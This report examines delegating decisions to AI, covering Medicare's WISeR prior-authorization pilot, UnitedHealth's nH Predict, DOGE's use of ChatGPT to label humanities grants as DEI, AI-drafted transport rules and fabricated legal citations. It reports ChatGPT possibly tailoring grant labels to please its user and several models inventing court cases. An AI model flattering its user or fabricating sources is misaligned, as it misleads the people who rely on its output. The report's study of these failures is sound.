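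That requirement also doesn't settle who really makes the decisions inside each company. Virtix Health tells doctors in its user guide that technology does not issue denials and that qualified clinicians review every one. Those clinicians decide the case if they read the whole medical record, but if they have only two minutes and a recommendation to refuse on the screen, they may just be approving it. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often did this when a supposed AI was wrong. CMS has published no figures on how long the clinicians spend on a case or how often they overrule the software.

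### What the released records contain

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act and released about 1,000 pages of records on September 8. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages on October 27.

Companies are supposed to answer requests within 72 hours. Internal status reports from the first months list many requests that waited longer, including one that had waited 83 days. The October release included letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters and the replies, which the table summarizes.

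| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Said it had joined late and that the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
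| Virtix Health, Washington | Decision letters were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned its patterns of refusals | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working after an extension to February 5 | None in the release |

Zyter added that it was meeting the program's deadlines by February 28. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if the company missed the deadlines in its corrective action plan. CMS later required a corrective action plan from Virtix as well, for failing to meet the 72-hour limit, according to *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a client note from the law firm Parker Poe.

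Most of these problems seem to have resulted from a hurried launch. CMS announced the program only six months before it began, and Innovaccer complained of changing requirements and too little time to test its software with doctors. Missing letters do not directly earn a company money, but they can protect its fee, because a doctor who has not received a decision or the reasons for it cannot easily contest it.

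The payment formula also leaves out the effects of delays. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures which used to take about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Some hospitals had hired extra staff for the paperwork. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the program, published the survey. In March, Ohio doctors answering a feedback form about Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while they waited. People with bad experiences are more likely to fill in such a form, so the responses don't show how common these cases were, but a late approval harmed those patients even though the decision was right.

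### How often the companies refuse

Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF, which relies on a status report dated March 30. Private insurers refused a far smaller share last year, between 2% and 25%, according to an analysis by the health policy organization KFF reported in *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026).

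WISeR's refusals are not entirely comparable with those of insurers, because insurers require authorization for many routine services, while WISeR covers only treatments that CMS chose because it considered them suspect. Doctors were also learning a new form in the first months, and a request refused for a missing document can be approved when it is resubmitted. But those explanations apply to the other states too, and CMS, which had the figures and a view of how the program should work, still questioned Virtix's refusals.

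In Ohio, Innovaccer had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80% by the middle of the year, according to slides it prepared with the Ohio State Medical Association (2026). It dismissed about 22% of the cases, for example because the treatment wasn't part of the program, and was waiting for medical records on another 15%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the 80% presumably applies only to cases Innovaccer had decided. If so, it had refused very roughly 5,700 requests.

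The Texas figures come from a Washington Post analysis that EFF cited in its lawsuit, as summarized by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Cohere initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, compared with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. Human reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that were not initially approved. If software made the first selection, this is good evidence that the reviewers were not just confirming its output. Over a fifth of all requests were valid but had to wait for human review.

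The total number of refusals is uncertain. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months. Terzo refers to the same release of records but gives 5,944 by two companies over three months. EFF and Terzo may have used different companies or different reports.

Even exact totals would not show how many refusals were wrong. A company could refuse 50% of requests and be right every time, if half the requests failed to meet Medicare's criteria, or refuse 10% and be wrong every time. As Hanson points out, the letters also do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

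The contractors Humata and Cohere both referred Think Global Health's questions about refusals to CMS. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said CMS was better placed to answer. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS how often doctors won reversals by talking to a contractor's clinician, when it would release its audits, and what would lead it to remove a contractor, according to Healthcare Dive.

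Independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of refusals at little cost. At an assumed $150 a case, reviewing 1,000 refusals would cost $150,000, about as much as a company earns from refusing a $5,000 treatment 155 times. CMS may already have much of this information because it audits decisions for the quality score.

### Would fewer checks be better?

CMS has a serious argument that Medicare paid for too much unnecessary care under the old arrangement. Doctors in Original Medicare earn more when they provide more care, and the contractors reviewed few of their claims. CMS cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to pain and complications. CMS points to a 2019 study estimating that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700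 premature deaths.

There is also evidence that prior authorization reduces spending. Medicare introduced it for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and Botox injections. According to CMS, half-yearly spending on them fell by almost a third, from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. This does not show that the missing treatments were unnecessary, and the pandemic may have contributed to the fall. The evaluation of another program, for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, is more useful because it looked at patients' health. It found no increase in emergency care, hospital admissions or deaths.

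In both of those programs, however, Medicare's regional contractors reviewed the requests, as they ordinarily do. The programs are evidence for prior authorization, but poor evidence for paying a reviewer per refusal. There is even less evidence on AI. CMS itself called that evidence "nascent" and cited a Massachusetts insurer whose tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time, a figure that measures the tool's speed.

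Researchers at the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, write that the limited evidence suggests insurers refuse more requests when they use AI. They expect the government's savings to depend on how often doctors use these treatments inappropriately and how aggressively the companies refuse them. In an American Medical Association survey cited by KFF Health News, 61% of doctors thought AI was increasing refusals. But doctors don't usually know whether an insurer used AI in a particular case, so the survey reflects their distrust of AI more than its effect on refusals.

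CMS could have paid the same companies, with the same software and clinicians, a fixed price per review instead of a share of the savings. Their costs would have been similar and they would have gained nothing from a wrong refusal, though the government would have had to pay for reviews that saved nothing. CMS could also exempt doctors whose requests almost always meet the criteria, which would reduce paperwork and leave fewer valid requests to refuse. It said in 2025 that it was exploring this for doctors with an approval rate of at least 90%. Compared with these alternatives, the pilot probably delegates too much. Whether it is worse than the light checking that came before depends on the unpublished error rate.

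In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) reported that in June federal officials were still defending prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients called the WISeR pilot "horrendous."

### The program in Congress

After GAO's decision, opponents tried to end the program. In July 2026 the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up Senator Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal it. Republicans were less united in the House, where the Republican-led Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill in June that would have barred the use of federal money to run WISeR or a similar program in Original Medicare.

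That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. The law expires on December 11, 2026. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027, so the program faces a less friendly Congress even if it survives the next spending bill.

CMS has said it may add companies, regions and treatments. EFF found a June 2025 planning document that lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, with a note that some would need urgent decisions. In urgent cases, weeks of delay, or a wrong refusal that a doctor needs three attempts to reverse, would do much more harm than with a knee operation.

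### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Private insurers had already faced complaints about letting software limit care. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a tool from the insurer UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with similar people in its records to predict how many days the patient will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving hospital. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount for each member, so the insurer saves money on every day of care it does not cover.

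In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had told its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted, down from an earlier target of 3%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers apply such a target to an average over many patients, an employee who gives one patient four extra days has to shorten other patients' stays to meet it.

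Employees under this target could formally override the tool, and they often had better information than the tool used, such as a therapist's note that the patient still could not climb the stairs at home. But the insurer's target counted overrides against them and did not penalize them for ending care too early if they followed the tool's predicted date. More accurate predictions would reduce the harm, but a target that tight would still discourage staff from correcting the remaining errors.

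The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth that month in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that only about 0.2% of members appealed when the insurer refused this kind of care, and that more than 90% of those who appealed won. Of 100,000 refusals, the alleged rates would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. The reversals would be weak evidence about the other 99,800 refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Techdirt's *Feds Have Warned Medicare Insurers That ‘AI’ Can’t Be Used* (2024) wrongly turned this kind of figure into a claim that the AI made major errors 90% of the time.

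The low appeal rate matters more for the insurer's incentives. If the insurer reverses 180 of every 100,000 refusals, it keeps the savings from 99.8% of them, whether or not they were correct. Patients who are refused care are often old and ill, and an appeal can take longer than the stay they are requesting. A family that wants the care to continue during the appeal may have to pay for it and hope to be reimbursed.

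UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. This could accurately describe the formal procedure even if STAT's reporting is right, because a tight enough target can lead staff to follow a prediction even when no rule requires it.

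In early 2024, CMS told Medicare Advantage insurers that they could not leave coverage decisions to an algorithm. WISeR has a similar safeguard, which requires a clinician for each refusal. Neither measure prevents a company from setting targets for its reviewers. In February 2025, the judge in the Minnesota case against UnitedHealth dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs pursue claims that the company had broken its contract with members and its duty of good faith to them. He did not rule on whether the tool had in practice decided anyone's coverage.

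## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds historical research, archives, museum exhibits and similar work. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created that year, chose which grants to cancel. One of them used ChatGPT to label many of the grants as related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Nobody had told him to use it, according to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Medicare and the US states bought their systems for a specific purpose.

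Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued. On May 7, 2026, federal judge McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

### Three weeks from first meeting to cancellation

In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. On February 26 he gave them 30 days to review their grants and contracts and cut spending. Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh, the two DOGE officials, first met the NEH's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or grant-making. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for terms such as "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants." On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, the agency's acting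 chairman, a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden, with about $322 million still to be paid.

On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top." Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. At 3:50 the next afternoon, Fox asked McDonald for final approval of a short list of grants to keep and said he would call in about an hour. Fox sent most of the cancellation notices on April 2, three weeks after the first meeting.

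The notices carried McDonald's name and email address. Fox had typed the signature, according to *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), filed by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and the other plaintiffs. McDonald testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he had not approved the individual cancellations and could not explain many of them. McMahon concluded that he had been powerless. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he had formal authority and DOGE had real authority. The notices also directed questions about the decisions to him, so he may fit Elish's concept of a moral crumple zone.

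### The agency had already done a review

NEH staff had begun reviewing the grants more than a month before DOGE arrived. The agency's chief information officer, Brett Bobley, sent program directors the criteria on February 7, 2025, in an email titled *NEH EO Award Review Spreadsheet*. He asked them to identify every award since 2021 that focused on or promoted environmental justice, DEI or "gender ideology," even in part. Bobley quoted the administration's definition of gender ideology but gave none for DEI, so staff had to judge for themselves what counted as DEI. They could add notes and mark an award for further discussion.

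Each director reviewed their own office's grants, wrote comments and rated each grant's connection to the three subjects as high, medium, low or N/A (no connection). Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, forwarded the results to DOGE on March 13 in an email titled *historical review of grants*. A few directors had not yet finished reviewing some agency-wide awards.

Fox rechecked the staff's ratings only when they did not support cancellation. If staff had linked a grant to DEI or gender ideology at all, he marked it as DEI, even if they had rated the link "low". He then put the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A through ChatGPT to look for a connection they had not found.

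McDonald objected on April 1 in an email exchange with Fox titled *NEH Grants Termination*. He and Wolfson had spent two full days reviewing the grants that staff had flagged, and he was very confident about that list. He was much less confident about the N/A list, which he called "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI." According to its "DEI Rationale" column, many of the projects had no direct connection to DEI. McDonald asked DOGE to keep at least those grants, but acknowledged that the decision was DOGE's and that DOGE also wanted to reduce the deficit. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

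### A yes or no in under 120 characters

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheet he sent to McDonald.

Fox did not tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he testified that he did not know how it understood the term. The words "at all" also made the question very broad, since almost any project about people could relate to DEI in some way. Bobley had asked more narrowly whether a grant focused on or promoted DEI. ChatGPT labeled a new edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law." It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building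 codes, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and an anthology of stories about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers.

Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications, which would have explained each project's purpose and methods. Cavanaugh testified that they had read the spreadsheet descriptions and considered them thorough. McDonald had not seen the applications behind every rationale, but when lawyers showed him several examples, he agreed that the rationale made no sense or did not identify any DEI component.

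McMahon chose her examples to illustrate the problem, so they do not give an error rate, and without a definition of DEI it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that promised an "inclusive" experience in its description. That may be a correct answer to Fox's question, since the "I" in DEI stands for "inclusion", but it is a poor reason to cancel an exhibit about whaling. Checking ChatGPT's answers would not have fixed this, because the weakness was in the question. A reviewer could have compared the explanation with the description and found nothing false.

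McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the user wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had tailored its answers to suit him. Nobody tested this. The many entries in which ChatGPT found no connection to DEI are some evidence against it, though a tendency to please the user could still have affected borderline cases.

### What reading the files would have cost

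The following estimates assume that an experienced employee costs $75 an hour, including overheads, and needs five minutes to assess a short description or an hour to read an application file.

| Check | Staff hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 1,162 short descriptions | 97 | $7,300 |
| Read a random sample of 100 application files | 100 | $7,500 |
| Read all 1,162 application files | 1,162 | $87,150 |

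The cancelled grants averaged about $71,000, so reading a file would have cost roughly 0.1% of the grant. The cancellation list *NEH Grants* (2026) includes a larger grant of $149,782 for a University of Michigan excavation in Sudan, all of it still unpaid.

The agency also had staff who could have read the files. Around the same time, it sent layoff notices to 116 employees, two-thirds of its workforce, according to Washington Technology's *Inside DOGE’s early days of pressure campaigns, rule breaking and ‘chaos’* (2026). If each had first read ten files, they would have covered almost all of the N/A list in under two working days. Not all of them were qualified to judge research projects, but even a tenth of them could have finished the list in about three weeks.

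The loss from a wrong cancellation is smaller than the full value of the grant, because the government keeps the unpaid money and can spend it on something else. Society loses the value of the abandoned work and suffers the disruption, minus whatever the money achieves elsewhere. Even if this loss were only a tenth of the average grant, or $7,100, reading the files would have been worthwhile if it had prevented one wrong cancellation in every 95 files.

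When a project was nearly finished, cancelling its grant could lose more than it saved. The writer William Goldstein had already received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant for a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, so cancelling it saved the government $10,000 but put the book at risk. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job for a project due to start on May 1. DOGE cancelled her grant four weeks before that date.

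### Speed as a way around objections

Time was scarcer than money in those three weeks, mostly because of pressure from DOGE. The official 30-day review period had ended in late March, and Cavanaugh complained that work at the NEH had been "dragging out for two or three weeks." McDonald told Fox that a proper review of the N/A list would take too long, and that he had not considered those grants individually because he knew DOGE wanted to move quickly.

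Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees would not be "dragging their feet on cancellations." He saw a delay in which staff could read the files and raise objections as a problem to avoid. Their objections might have been correct, but they would have reduced the number of cancellations.

DOGE also rewarded volume. According to ACLS, Cavanaugh reported the savings from cancelled grants and contracts to his superiors every week. A wrongful cancellation added as much to that total as a justified one, similar to how wrongful recoveries counted toward the Dutch tax authority's target. In May 2025, DOGE announced on X that the NEH cancellations had saved $163 million.

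### Did ChatGPT decide anything?

Fox and Cavanaugh had a political aim before they used ChatGPT. McDonald understood that the administration wanted a "clean slate," and Wolfson testified that the two men had made clear they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. In its report on the ruling, CBS News wrote that DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help come up with rationales for the cancellations.

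The numbers in ACLS's filing support that description. Fox submitted 1,162 grants to ChatGPT. He and Cavanaugh later reviewed about 400 that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, which suggests that ChatGPT answered yes for roughly 750. Grants marked as DEI could not be spared, so a yes from ChatGPT made cancellation nearly certain. The officials treated the unflagged grants as wasteful unless they fitted the administration's priorities, and spared only about 40, so about 90% of those were cancelled too.

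If the officials had spared the grants ChatGPT labelled as DEI at the same rate as those it didn't, about 75 more would have survived, or around 5% of the number they cancelled. The estimate is rough because the lists may not match exactly. It could be too high, since the officials mainly spared projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, which ChatGPT was unlikely to label as DEI.

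By this measure, ChatGPT decided the outcome of few grants. People made the main decision, which was to cancel nearly every grant from the Biden years. But Fox did delegate the labeling under the definition used here. The government could not point to a single case in which he had read ChatGPT's explanation, disagreed and kept the grant. He could have accepted the ratings the staff had already made, which would have been better and cost nothing more. This was over-delegation if the purpose was to identify DEI grants. But if the officials wanted to cancel as many grants as possible, accuracy mattered little to them, and they had no reason to spend anything on checking the labels.

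The labels still gave Fox a specific reason to show McDonald for each of several hundred cancellations, without Fox having to think of one. Writing 750 explanations by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken Fox about 63 hours, and having to write that Roman law is a DEI subject might have made him reconsider. McDonald assumed that DOGE's explanations reflected somebody's judgment, and Fox did not tell him where they came from.

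The recipients never had a chance to dispute the labels. Every notice used nearly identical wording and cited an executive order that did not mention the NEH. The plaintiffs learned of ChatGPT's role only through the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

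### The government's "chosen instrument"

In court the government argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context in the descriptions and "inform" the rationales. McMahon understood this as a claim that any discrimination against particular viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing and not the government's. The words she quoted from the government's brief are milder, and could also mean that ChatGPT had played too small a part to matter.

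She rejected the attempt to separate the two, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument." DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it," and to lawyers' excuses for citing cases that an AI invented. Fox had also testified that he agreed with several of the labels. He defended the label on a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana, saying the film focused on a single race.

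This reasoning does not depend on how much ChatGPT influenced the outcome, because the officials either made the decisions themselves and used it only for wording, or chose to let its answers decide. The fact that many labels were wrong did not help the government either. McMahon held that DOGE's reason for cancelling a grant was what mattered, so a recipient whose project had nothing to do with DEI could still win. She added that Congress had told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority communities, among others, so DOGE had treated some of the subjects the law told the agency to fund as disqualifying.

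In the Michigan case, an appeals court had likewise refused to let FAST Enterprises shift the blame to its software. Both rulings concern the US Constitution, and neither settles who pays when a private company's AI makes an ordinary mistake.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, inform every affected recipient and not cancel the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order immediate payment or award damages. A temporary order in 2025 had already suspended the cancellations and stopped the government from spending the money elsewhere, but she found that the recipients were still without their grants 13 months after the notices. Fox and Cavanaugh were defendants only in their official capacities, so the ruling imposed no personal penalty on them. Stronger rules about responsibility do little to change officials' incentives if the consequences arrive a year later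 and fall on the government as a whole.

### Transportation rules in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation has set speed targets for work in which mistakes can kill people. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air, gas pipelines from exploding and trains carrying toxic chemicals on the rails. Writing a complex rule can take months or years, but Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

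According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was not yet published.

Supporters can point out that a draft has no legal force. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews important rules, and the public can normally comment on a proposal before it becomes final. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would do the rest. Much of a typical rule is routine background, which the presenter called "word salad." A useful safety rule that arrives two years late also leaves people exposed to the danger for two more years.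 Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it would make sense to try such AI tools, but with a lot of skepticism.

The two targets are compatible with careful checking, since a draft that takes 20 minutes leaves almost the whole 30 days for review. Checking becomes harder when the department tries to produce many rules at once. If five lawyers have 800 working hours between them in a month, they can spend all 800 on one draft but only 80 on each of ten. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Trump returned to office.

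Checking a draft rule is also much harder than checking a one-line label. A reader can compare ChatGPT's reason for flagging a grant with the grant's description in a minute or two. But to notice that a pipeline rule is missing an exception, a reviewer needs to know the law and the technology about as well as someone who could have written the rule. One employee had the impression that the staff's future job would be to "proofread this machine product." Proofreading might not have been enough even for the document Gemini produced at the demonstration, which appeared to lack the regulatory text, the part that would have become law.

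Whether "good enough" is a sensible standard depends on the rule. For an update to a reporting form, a quick draft and a short review may well be the best use of a lawyer's time. For a rule on inspecting aircraft, the department would save a few weeks of work, but passengers would bear most of the risk from an error. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules and warned that "people are going to get hurt." The harm from a crash would be permanent, whereas a court can order the government to reinstate a cancelled grant.

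## Fabricated citations in court filings and a consultancy report

Lawyers have filed invented cases even though citations are easy to check and responsibility for them is clear. Looking up a cited case takes a few minutes, far less than reviewing a draft safety rule, and the lawyer who signs a filing is personally answerable for what it cites. Opponents also have good reason to expose mistakes, which benefit claimants and patients rarely have the means to do. Yet since 2023, courts around the world have dealt with false material from AI in more than 2,000 matters.

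### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,203 matters

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. His lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply to a motion to dismiss the case. They later explained that their limited research subscription made federal precedents hard to find. The reply cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Researchers call such invented output a hallucination. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

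In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, partly because they had not admitted what they had done. His order in *Mata v. Avianca* (S.D.N.Y. 2023) quotes Rule 11, the federal rule on improper filings, which limits a sanction to "what suffices to deter repetition."

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since recorded such cases in a public database. By October 2026 it listed 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from that year, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The legal data company Vaquill (2026) analyzed a slightly earlier version with 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were in the United States and the rest were in dozens of other countries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207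 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

These are counts of detected cases, not error rates. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing, and many of the entries ended with a warning. Nobody knows how many filings contained false citations that went unnoticed, or how many lawyers used AI without trouble. Part of the increase must come from wider use of AI and from judges looking harder. Demir notes that in 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it did not support. Such citations are harder to spot than invented cases, so the database probably misses more of them.

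Better models had not solved the problem by late 2025. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or carried the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test. Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

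### How invented cases got past several lawyers

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, two law firms represented a client suing an insurer. According to an order from the federal court in Los Angeles (C.D. Cal., 2025), a lawyer at the first firm, Ellis George, used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the second, K&L Gates, whose lawyers copied the research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked it. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know that the research came from AI, according to the AI Incident Database. They probably trusted it as they would a colleague's work, which may contain mistakes but very rarely contains imaginary cases. Similarly, the acting head of the US humanities agency did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons for cancelling the agency's grants.

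The special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, could not find two of the authorities and emailed the lawyers. K&L Gates sent a version without them later that day, but other errors remained. In all, 9 of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were flawed, according to Today's General Counsel's *Sanctions for Undisclosed AI Use Underscore Risks of Generative Tools in Litigation* (2025). The special master ordered the firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 for the insurer's costs, according to Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys' AI Briefing Errors* (2025). He also struck the brief and denied the client the evidence it had requested. He called the episode a "collective debacle" but did not sanction any individual lawyer, according to the ABA Journal.

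In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, decided in Wyoming in February 2025, three lawyers signed a document that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One of the lawyers, Rudwin Ayala, had uploaded a draft to the AI platform of his firm, Morgan & Morgan, and asked it to add federal cases from Wyoming. The judge fined Ayala $3,000 and removed him from the case. The other two were fined $1,000 each for signing the document, although Vaquill notes that apparently nobody had given it to them to review.

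Courts differ on how to treat a lawyer who relied on others. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. One was local counsel, who typically handles filings for lawyers from elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Liu and colleagues list three more cases in which lawyers said they lacked time to check carefully.

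Payment terms may matter as well. Lawyers who bill by the hour can often charge the client for checking, but those who work for a fixed fee or a share of the damages get no extra pay for it. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 56% of the filings came from the plaintiff's side and 31% from the defense. US plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the damages, but this is only weak support for the explanation because the study had no data on fees. Of the firms involved, 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Such firms make up much of the profession, so this does not show that their lawyers are more careless, but they have fewer people to share the checking.

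### Two judges who signed AI-assisted orders

Courts have made the same mistake. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors. The orders misquoted state law, named people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked both judges on October 6 whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) replied two weeks later in letters to the head of the courts' administrative office, and Grassley published the letters.

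Neals wrote that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help with drafting. Particle News's summary of the letters adds that the orders were early drafts that went onto the public record without full review. GigaLaw's *Two Federal Judges Admit Using AI to Prepare 'Error-Ridden' Orders* (2025) reports that neither order went through the usual checks in the judges' offices. According to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*, Wingate said he removed his order because "it would be confusing to leave a flawed opinion on the record."

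Rule 11 does not apply to judges, and neither Neals nor Wingate stood to gain a fee by saving time. This is some evidence that money is not the main cause. Both had a review procedure, but each still issued an unreviewed draft as an order. Neals has now banned his staff from drafting with AI. Wingate requires a review by a second person and a printed copy of every case the draft cites, so a clerk has to find the cases to finish the work.

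### Would a rational firm check?

The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations. If a junior lawyer's time costs $150 an hour and it takes two minutes to confirm that a case exists, checking all 27 would take 54 minutes and cost $135. Reading enough of the cases to see whether they support the argument might take 15 minutes each, or about $1,010 for the whole brief.

If errors are independent, GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57% gives about an 84% chance (1 − 0.9343²⁷) that at least one of the 27 citations is false. Real errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower this figure. In the US lawyer cases that Vaquill counted, the median payment was $3,000, but only 158 of the 587 entries (27%) recorded a payment. The table shows the average penalty a firm can expect if it skips the check, first assuming that detection always leads to a $3,000 penalty and then assuming that it does so 27% of the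 time.

| Chance that someone notices the false citation | Expected penalty if one always follows | Expected penalty if one follows in 27% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $126 | $34 |
| 10% | $252 | $68 |
| 50% | $1,260 | $340 |
| 90% | $2,268 | $612 |

The $135 check pays for itself once the chance of detection exceeds about 5% in the middle column, or 20% in the right-hand one. A lawyer who is caught may also have to answer the judge's questions. If that takes ten hours of unpaid work, worth $1,500 on top of the penalty, the 20% threshold falls to 7%. A more reliable tool gives the lawyer less reason to check its citations. With the best GPT-4o model's error rate, the chance of a false citation in the brief falls to 28% and the threshold rises to about 21%.

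The chance of detection is unknown, but it is probably well above these thresholds when a competent lawyer represents the other side, since a fake case is easy to spot and embarrasses the person who cited it. The chance is lower if nobody opposes the filing or the court is overloaded. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes a Georgia case in which a judge ruled for a party that had apparently relied on invented citations, and an appeals panel overturned the order. Opponents may also become less vigilant as they use the same tools. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI, according to Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*.

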